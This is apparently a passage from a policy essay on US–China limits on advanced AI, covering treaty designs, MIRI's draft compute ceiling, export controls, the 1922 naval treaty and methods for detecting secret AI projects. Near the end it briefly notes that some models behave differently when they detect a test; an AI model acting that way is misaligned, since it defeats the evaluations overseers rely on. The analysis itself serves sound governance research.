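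At least one prominent Chinese scientist favours a slower pace. In January the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), an interview about superintelligence with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng warned that an AI arms race would do immeasurable harm, and said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush for quick results. China Daily published an English version in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". State media can therefore print the case for slowing down when a Chinese scientist makes it, which suggests that some of the hostility in September was towards the Americans who were asking.

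Beijing's interest in limits will also depend on how capable it expects AI to become. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in human-level AI, but not yet in superintelligence. If China's leaders think the same, they have little fear of American supremacy and so little reason to make concessions to prevent it. That could change quickly, since the same companies now talk openly about self-improving AI. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

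## Choosing what to limit, in what ratio and for how long

Because Beijing and Washington object to different limits, the choice of what to limit affects who will sign, as well as how much danger the limits remove. Most proposals follow one of five designs:

- A freeze in place stops every country at its present level.
- A common ceiling sets one level that nobody may exceed.
- Under shared development, rivals build advanced AI together and all of them get the results.
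- A ban on particular military uses leaves AI itself alone.
- Under imposed limits, a stronger coalition restricts other countries but not itself.

The table applies the designs to two hypothetical countries. The leader starts at 100 on an index of AI capability and the follower at 80. If they race for five years, the leader reaches 400 and the follower reaches 200.

| Design | Leader and follower after five years | Leader's reason to accept | Follower's reason to accept |
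|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | 100 and 80 | It keeps its margin | The margin stops growing |
| Common ceiling at 120 | 120 and 120 | Its rival has less reason to attack and cannot overtake it | It draws level |
| Shared development | 200 and 200 | It calms its rival without stopping progress | It gets AI it could not build alone |
| Ban on particular military uses | 400 and 200 | It gives up little | Its deterrent is safer, if the ban holds |
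| Imposed limits | 400 and 80 | It gives up nothing | It avoids punishment and may receive benefits |

Supremacy depends mainly on the gap, and imposed limits produce the widest gap, wider even than an open race does. The highest level also matters, because if shared development broke down, both partners would resume racing from 200, where a lead of a few months might be worth much more than at 100.

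A freeze is the simplest design to describe, but its effect depends on what it covers. If it stops new models but not new chips, the leader can run more copies of its best model every year. The follower can accept a freeze only if the existing gap is harmless. A lead of about seven months is probably harmless, so a follower that wanted only a balance of power could sign, but one that expected to overtake the leader would refuse.

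Shared development requires the most from the leader, which would have to give its rival the algorithms behind its lead. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find that very hard to accept. Even with identical models, the partners would not be equally strong, because the one with more chips could run more copies. The partnership would also look threatening to outside powers such as India or Russia, which would face two powers with a joint lead instead of a single leader.

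### A ceiling in detail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 its governance team published a detailed proposal for a ceiling, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

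| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

The chip rules support these thresholds. Within 120 days, each member must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared and monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group with a few undeclared chips could train small models but would struggle to exceed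 the ceiling.

Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the chips. Members of the agreement could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread over many small sites, or improve AI chips or how they are made. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. The draft restricts research because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ operations after four years would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ at the start, since 3⁴ = 81.

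Companies had passed this ceiling before MIRI proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. The draft lets their owners keep running them. For existing models the limit is therefore closer to a freeze than a ceiling, because the leader could keep using its best model while no follower could legally train an equal. The drafters concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, but at first it would lose only the chance to extend that lead.

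In August 2025 the drafters doubted that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved greatly since then, and a country might now use one to design weapons or better algorithms without training anything new. A government worried about supremacy would want to limit how many chips may run the leader's best models, or to let the follower train models that are just as good.

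Such a government might also prefer a higher ceiling. MIRI sets a low one because it fears that a single mistake could kill everyone. To preserve a balance, members only need to prevent a large gap from opening, and a ceiling slightly above the leader's best model could do that while giving up less medical and economic progress. MIRI does hope for support from governments with other motives, and writes that "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment".

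### Military uses

MIRI's draft has no article on military AI. An army could train a system to find missile launchers in satellite images without telling anyone, provided it used fewer than 10²² computing operations, which is enough for many image-recognition models. With the same amount of extra training, it could adapt an older general-purpose model to plan military operations or search for weaknesses in foreign networks. It could also put AI in drones. The draft does not cover interceptors or radar satellites.

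Under the draft, the army would have to declare any data centre with more computing power than 16 H100s, though foreign inspectors would get less physical access to sensitive sites. Training runs for military AI that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be difficult, because the army would have to show its code and data to inspectors from its main rival.

A leader could therefore pursue parts of a disarming attack under this ceiling, but it would probably lack the cheap AI engineering that Pimpale's plan depends on.

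A ban on military uses would restrict activities that the draft does not. One example is the rule on human involvement in military decisions that Trump and Xi agreed to at their November summit, AsiaOne reported. Xi also called there for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither principle sets a limit that an inspector could measure.

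MIRI's team suggests another ban as an early step towards its full agreement. The United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, financial systems, hospitals and election networks. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not prohibit testing them.

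Governments can readily sign promises of this kind because they keep the capability. A model that finds weaknesses in its owner's networks can also find them in a rival's, so its owner could break the promise within hours. A ban on hardware would take much longer to break. The attacker Pimpale describes, for example, would need years to put its interceptors in orbit. A treaty against orbital interceptors would obstruct that plan without preventing any medical discoveries, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks or a weapon that nobody has thought of. A government that mainly fears missile defence should start with hardware, while one that mainly fears surprises needs limits on AI itself.

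### The ratio of 1922

Rivals that cannot agree on equality may still agree on a ratio. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers, then the most powerful ships afloat. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could each keep 175,000. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries stopped building most such ships for ten years. They also scrapped dozens of ships, which the treaty listed by name.

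Japanese planners had wanted 70% of American strength. They believed an attacking fleet had to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. At a ratio of 10:7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and at 10:6, 1.67 times as strong. The difference between 60% and 70% therefore seemed to decide whether Japan could defend itself.

Japan accepted 60% partly because Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo believed that it could not win a building race against a much richer country. The navy already took nearly a third of Japan's national budget. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet without strong bases nearby would be less dangerous to Japan, and this partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions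 to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60% if they held firm.

A similar exchange might make unequal limits on AI acceptable. The leader could keep a larger share of the permitted compute and give up the interceptors and satellites it would need to exploit its advantage. The follower would have weaker AI but a safer deterrent.

A ratio of 5:3 in the size of training runs would be a fairly small handicap. Under a fixed limit on compute, most progress would come from better algorithms. If these cut the compute needed to a third each year, the country with the smaller allowance would reach each level later by

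ln(5/3) / ln 3 ≈ 0.46 years,

or about five and a half months. That is slightly less than the lead Pimpale credits the United States with today. If restrictions on research slowed progress so that algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the delay would grow to about 15 months. A ratio in the total number of chips would have a further effect, because the leader could run five copies of a model for every three that its rival ran.

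After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, navies competed in building the ships it limited less strictly. The treaty restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies began building cruisers of exactly that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Washington treaty had also let its members convert some unfinished ships into aircraft carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

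Limits on training large models would probably also push countries towards activities the limits don't cover, such as running existing models on more chips, working on algorithms in secret and building small specialised systems for their armed forces. Negotiators cannot limit everything, but they can start with whichever of these activities would most threaten a deterrent.

Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio, and the London treaty angered them further. By 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria and wanted to expand further, so it no longer valued the balance it had accepted in 1922. That December it gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington limits ended on 31 December 1936. Within a year Japan had started building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old maximum size. Japan ended this treaty as the follower, whereas it was the leader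 that ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

China would be harder to satisfy than Japan was. Japan expected to fall further behind in a race, while Pimpale thinks a long AI race would favour China. A country that was years behind might find a ratio of 5:3 generous, but one that expects to draw level soon will ask for something close to parity.

### Limits that a coalition imposes

A sufficiently strong coalition could restrict its rivals without their agreement. Amodei's coalition of democracies would do so from the start. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, it would secure its own supply chain and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei hopes that non-democracies would eventually join by choice.

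Aschenbrenner would wait to make a deal until the United States had nearly won, and the deal would then bind China to rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Under either plan, the leader's advantage keeps growing until the follower gives in, which makes the commitment problem worse.

American export controls are a partial version of this design. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. At first, its default was to refuse licences, but in January 2026 it began to judge applications for some chips case by case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

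The new policy required sellers to arrange independent testing in the United States and keep their shipments to China and Macau within a 50% cap, according to the law firm Finnegan. The US government would also take 25% of the revenue from the sales, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

The controls then tightened again. In May, Quartz (2026) reported BIS guidance that sellers also needed licences to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule against Chinese companies getting round the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres.

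The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its terms. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears buyers there will divert them, though some sales to American companies are exempt. The rule formally removes most of the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing, including a category for controlling AI models.

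"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing capacity. An H100 provides 15,824 units, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

A cluster of 758 H100s is about 47 times the size of the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, it could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power in one foreign data centre to break MIRI's ceiling twice a month without crossing the American threshold.

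Export controls slow China but leave American developers free to continue, so they widen the gap between the two without lowering the highest level that anyone reaches. Washington also loosened and then tightened the controls within a single year, which gives Beijing little reason to rely on any particular version of them. But Washington could offer to relax them if China accepts a common ceiling, which would give China something more tangible than a promise. If the agreement then failed, the chips China had obtained through it would help it race.

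### Restraining the enforcer

Imposed limits may create the danger they are meant to prevent, because a coalition strong enough to stop a nuclear power from building advanced AI could use the same advantage to impose any other demand. A state that is behind in the AI race may see little difference between losing it and submitting to such a coalition.

Carlsmith worries most about arrangements in which one project or country both approves new AI and controls the AI that results. A government can separate the two roles within its own country. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies American aircraft but does not build them. No neutral authority is strong enough to do the same between countries, so the power to approve tends to go to whoever already has the best AI. He would be concerned even if a coalition of democracies held that power.

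The coalition's smaller members should be concerned too. If they help the United States gain supremacy, they will be no more able than its rivals to resist a later American government that treats them badly.

Carlsmith answers that designers could divide oversight among independent bodies, require transparency and include end dates. Two drafts divide oversight differently. Under MIRI's draft, the governing council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates a council of 15 that decides most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and other countries are elected to the remaining ten. Mutual vetoes protect the two leading powers from each other but leave other countries unprotected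 from both. Majority voting gives smaller countries more influence, but eight of them could outvote the United States and China together, so neither is likely to accept it.

Voting rules would not bind a coalition that could defeat everyone else, so its partners would need control over something physical. MIRI's team mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and data centres in third countries that could seize them.

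Countries in the chip supply chain already share some of this power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the main processors for AI chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore slow an American bid for supremacy, but only gradually, because the United States could keep using the chips it already had.

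Limits with an end date lapse unless both sides agree to renew them, so the side that wants to keep them has to persuade the other. MIRI's draft has no end date, and either leading power can veto a higher ceiling. A follower that liked the ceiling could therefore hold the leader under it until the leader withdrew. The drawback of an end date is that each side knows when to be ready for the limits to lapse. Japanese designers were working on *Yamato* well before the naval limits expired.

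Divided oversight and end dates also face the commitment problem. A coalition that had supremacy could ignore the other overseers and stay in power after the end date. These safeguards can work only if the coalition accepts them while its rivals can still resist. It would therefore have to accept them before it has the advantage that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want it to have when it negotiates.

### Approving the next step

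Carlsmith prefers rules that continue to apply at each new level of AI, with a way to approve the next step, over one long pause followed by an unlimited race. Within a country, a company could show a regulator why its next model would be safe without revealing its methods to competitors. This would be harder between rival countries, because a government would have to assume that some of the regulator's staff worked for the other side and that anything they learned could speed up a secret project.

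Under MIRI's draft, a developer that wants to train a model in the monitored range must provide all its training code and supervised access to its data. Inspectors may not take storage devices away, but they can remember useful ideas they see. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* protects secrets better, since the international agency does not share information about declared training with members unless it finds a violation. It also treats 30 days without a response from the agency as approval, although the agency can extend the deadline. This prevents a rival from blocking a project by doing nothing, but an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through.

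Carlsmith considers several other possible solutions. Members could share their secrets freely, which would eliminate the leader's advantage in algorithms. They could refuse all further development. They might also find more neutral evaluators, or use AI to check a project without exposing its methods.

Members who care only about the military balance do not need to judge whether a model is safe, so they could simply raise the ceiling for everyone on fixed dates. Nobody would have to hand over code for approval. If the ceiling doubled every year, it would be 32 times as high after five years. A country with better algorithms would still get more from each increase, but its rival would have time to respond. A government that fears losing control of AI would object strongly, because nobody would have tested the larger models.

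Members with different motives would therefore disagree about when to lift the limits. The conditions MIRI's team suggests include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. A government that doubts alignment risk might see these conditions as a permanent ban. It would ask instead whether each side's nuclear forces could survive an attack and whether the gap in AI between the sides was still small. Members should settle which test applies before they sign, because afterwards each can accuse the other of changing the terms.

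### How long a ceiling can last

Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. Carlsmith estimates that if the leader stopped and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Limits on compute would probably slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

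Members could compensate for more efficient algorithms by lowering the compute limit over time. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, members would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years to keep capability constant. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about nine days. At that point the limit would have to cover university laboratories to be effective. Carlsmith expects a large coalition to be able to rely on limits of this kind for at least a few years, but sees algorithmic progress as a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades.

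A government that wants a balance can welcome a follower that openly catches up under a shared limit. A secret project is more dangerous, because the countries that keep their promises fall behind.

The race that follows a pause could also be faster than the one before it. Suppose that the number of chips doubles every year during a four-year pause, and that algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year despite the limits. The first country to resume could then train a model with

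2⁴ × 1.5⁴ ≈ 81

times as much effective compute as before the pause. Under the old rate of progress, algorithms alone would have taken four years to produce the same improvement. A sudden shift of this kind gives the other side little time to bargain, and so makes preventive war more likely.

Limiting chip supply would make the end of a pause less abrupt. If factories only replaced old chips, the jump in this example would be about fivefold instead of 81-fold. For this reason, MIRI's draft lets the council cap annual production. Existing chips could still support a rapid breakout. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in under three hours, and a run 100 times as large would take them about 12 days.

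The draft requires a member to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the member must disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad under supervision. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply, and the remaining members would have to decide whether to enforce the rule. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them at the start would give members much more warning, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's team decided against this because it would end the useful services existing AI provides.

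## Checking that nobody is building in secret

Members of a restraint regime do not have to catch every violation. They have to catch a serious one early enough to respond before it brings the violator supremacy. Let *D* be the time they take to detect a secret project, *R* the time they then need to respond, and *B* the breakout time, from the start of the project until nobody can undo its lead. The checks are good enough when

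*D* + *R* < *B*.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar test to a leader that has paused while a follower may be cheating. The leader must be able to respond before the follower catches up with the paused frontier. If it restarts in time, it keeps some of its lead. But the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, so a project that starts later catches up sooner. In the paper's model, a project that starts when the agreement begins takes 12 months to catch up, one that starts a year later takes 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years takes 5.7 months. A response that takes nine months would be fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later.

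Response time also depends on whether the honest members have kept their large data centres or have to rebuild them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions a plan to build one in 12 months, and a frontier facility that was built in about four months.

After catching up, the violator would still have to pull ahead and turn its lead into weapons to gain supremacy. Pimpale thinks this would take two to five years. A government that worries only about supremacy therefore has more time than one that fears losing control of AI. It should not count on all of it, though, because a project that automated its own research might pull ahead quickly.

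### How long a secret project would need

Carlsmith's estimate of how soon a secret project could catch up with a paused leader depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every *h* months, a project with a share *s* of the frontier's compute catches up after

*h* × log₂(1/*s*) months.

When *h* is 8, as in Carlsmith's example, a project with 10% of the compute needs about 27 months and one with 1% needs about 53. So if inspectors find nine-tenths of a project's chips, they delay it by only about 27 months.

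The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Carlsmith gives their range as 5 to 14 months, so the 10% project would need 17 to 47 months.

Newer estimates are even further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6 times a year if data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, one of them for the cost of running models, and gets about 2.5 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones.

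| Source | Compute needed halves every | Project with 10% catches up in | Project with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 18 months | 59 months | 118 months |
| Tadepalli | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach leaves out better training data, which accounts for a large part of recent progress according to Epoch AI's article. A secret project could also use better data, and it could distill a frontier model that remains in service. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The higher estimates are therefore more relevant to cheating, and an adviser should plan for 12 months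 rather than 27.

A pause would probably slow this progress, partly by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a ban would also cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

Another reason is that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute may explain most of the progress that earlier studies measured. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. According to Tadepalli, the paper attributes a gain of only 2.6 times between 2012 and 2023 to innovations that do not depend on scale. At that rate, the 10% project would need about 26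 years. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers who could not get more compute might find better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Automated research would speed up progress. If AI made research three times as fast, 27 months would become nine. Tadepalli asks when such a speed-up could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and staff, which is roughly the position of a secret project. AI would have to take over more research tasks and need less compute to run, so that the same chips could run more automated researchers. Both happened fast enough to sustain the speed-up in 49% of simulations covering the range of published evidence. Tadepalli does not treat this as a probability, and the model leaves out compute for experiments, which a small hidden project would lack. At the model's central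 estimates, though, reducing the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would stop the speed-up from sustaining itself. Restrictions on research could therefore matter a lot even if they only partly worked.

### Chip factories and sales

New chips are the easiest part of an AI project to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that besides ASML and TSMC, the industry depends on just three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs. Inspectors at a few factories could register each chip and follow it to a monitored site. If they lost track of too many, members could halt production. A secret factory for advanced chips is not a realistic danger in the next few years, because such factories are too large and complex to hide.

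Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, so the missing chips could support a serious secret project if one government had collected most of them.

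*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that armies might refuse to declare the chips in their own data centres. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they leave few sales records.

Starting early would help. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. If sales had always grown at this rate, buyers would have acquired

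1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

of all existing AI computing power within the past year. A government that began to register new chips a year before an agreement would therefore have records of more than half the total when it took effect.

Export controls on AI chips offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as an established method and inspection by video as relatively established. It also proposes newer checks. A seller could ask a customer at short notice to return particular chips, which would be difficult if the customer had smuggled them onward. Auditors could check how much computing power cloud companies provide to each client.

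### Large data centres and their power use

Outsiders can spot a data centre by its cooling equipment and its steady demand for electricity, but both are harder to detect at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centres of three sizes.

| Computing power | Electricity | What an outsider could see | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building this small | Good |
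| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites also have far more lookalikes, since perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have 200 false alarms to investigate.

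A government that tried hard could hide something larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might power a hidden site without using the public grid. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those from a year earlier, so after three years a site with new chips drawing the same power would have about four times the computing power.

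We can use the earlier formula to estimate how soon such a site could match the paused frontier model. Suppose that model was trained in the largest known data centre, and the secret project trained for the same length of time. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would have about 7% of that data centre's compute. It would catch up in about 31 months if the compute needed to match the model halved every eight months, or 14 months if it fell at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate. A site with 10,000 H100s would take 58 or 26 months under the same two assumptions.

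No satellite could find a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. One such cluster hardly matters, but 625 of them would equal a single site with 10,000 chips. Barnett considers spreading training across many small clusters one of the main ways to get around a limit on compute. Internet providers could look for the unusual traffic between the clusters, although a skilled government might disguise it.

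### Declared chips and what they compute

Inspectors at a declared data centre have to establish that each job was what its owner said and that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking. The chips themselves could keep a secure log. Devices on the cables could record the data passing between chips. Power meters could show how hard the chips had worked, while a small cluster that both sides trusted re-ran part of the declared job to see whether the results matched. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

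Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The strictest form of auditing, which includes taking sample chips apart and monitoring constantly for deception, is not yet feasible.

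If members trusted none of these methods, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm they were off. That would be reliable, but members would lose all the services the chips provide.

Limits on training are much easier to check than limits on use. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading publicly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a single portable drive. Nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model, so a follower should assume that the leader still has every model it has trained. This also weakens the breakout formula, because a leader that cheated could use its hidden chips to improve its best model instead of training an equal from scratch.

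### Research and the people who do it

Research on algorithms is harder to find than hardware because it can use so few chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. It would also need people who can advance the frontier, and there are probably only tens of thousands of them. Automated researchers would remove that need and would be much easier to hide than people.

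Scher lists 28 ways to check on research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most useful against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI regime could offer similar rewards and asylum for the informant's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at the sites they visit.

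Another of Scher's proposals would make secret research less useful even if the research went undiscovered. Inspectors would review the code for every training run on a monitored cluster and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret team with a better algorithm could then use it only on hidden chips, because using it on a large declared cluster would expose the team.

| What to check | Usable now | Needs more development |
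|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factory records and inspections | Tamper-resistant chips that report their location |
| Hidden sites | Satellite images, power records and informants | Reliable detection below 10 megawatts |
| Declared chips | Visiting inspectors, or switching chips off | Secure logs, devices on cables and trusted power meters |
| Research | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Automated code review that rivals both trust |

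The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can hide research. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its work on the weapons the treaty banned. Part of this work operated under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research. The convention took effect in 1975 but provided for no inspectors. Carlsmith cites the programme as a case in which weak verification let a huge effort continue for many years at many sites.

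In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the argument lasted for years. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992.

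Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, and even the Sverdlovsk accident came four years after. Both delays are longer than the 27 months in Carlsmith's example. The Soviet programme also employed tens of thousands of people, many more than a secret team working on algorithms would need. But AI inspectors would have an advantage, because an algorithm cannot produce a frontier model without a lot of chips, and they can look for those chips even if they never find the researchers.

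A steady chance of discovery can still be too low if the breakout is fast. Suppose the members have a 5% chance of discovering a secret project each month and need six months to respond. If the project takes 27 months to catch up, they have 21 months to find it, and their chance of doing so is

1 − 0.95²¹ ≈ 66%.

If the secret project takes 12 months, members have only six months to discover it, and at 5% a month their chance of doing so falls to 26%. In the worked comparison of joining and racing, cheating was the better choice when the chance of discovery was below about 60%. To reach 60% in six months, members would need about a 14% chance of discovery each month, nearly three times as high.

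### What inspection gives away

Automated checks that report only whether a rival's code breaks the rules could reduce the risk that inspectors carry away its secrets. Each side would then need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the checking program.

Inspection also produces targeting information. A register of data centres with their chips and power supplies would show an attacker where a few missiles or a cyberattack would do the most damage. Visits to military bases could reveal even more, such as the layout of air defences. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power records and supply-chain documents might replace some visits to sensitive sites. Members could also agree to move AI chips off missile bases before inspections began, so that inspectors wouldn't need to go there. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the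 START treaties despite deep mistrust, but each already knew roughly where the other's missile silos were.

Checks on research could do the most harm at home. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed for high confidence that nobody is running a secret project would be "extremely scary in itself".

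A government that doubts alignment risk can accept less thorough checks, because it only has to find projects large enough to give a rival supremacy. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to operations that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt most academic research. Checking only projects of that size might be enough for a government concerned only with supremacy, as long as a frontier model needs thousands of chips.

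### How failure would show

A member might first notice that a rival's AI had become better than the rules should allow. Scher suggests testing models for gains that the permitted compute and known methods cannot explain. Such tests would expose a country that used its secret advances in public products, but not one that kept its best model hidden. The results would also be ambiguous, because nobody can predict a model's capabilities very accurately and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

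Researchers' movements may reveal more than their publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that scientists in the two countries were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Under limits on AI research, a lack of published frontier work would mean little because most of that work would be illegal anyway. It would be more suspicious if dozens of leading researchers left their jobs at about the same time and their government refused to let inspectors interview them.

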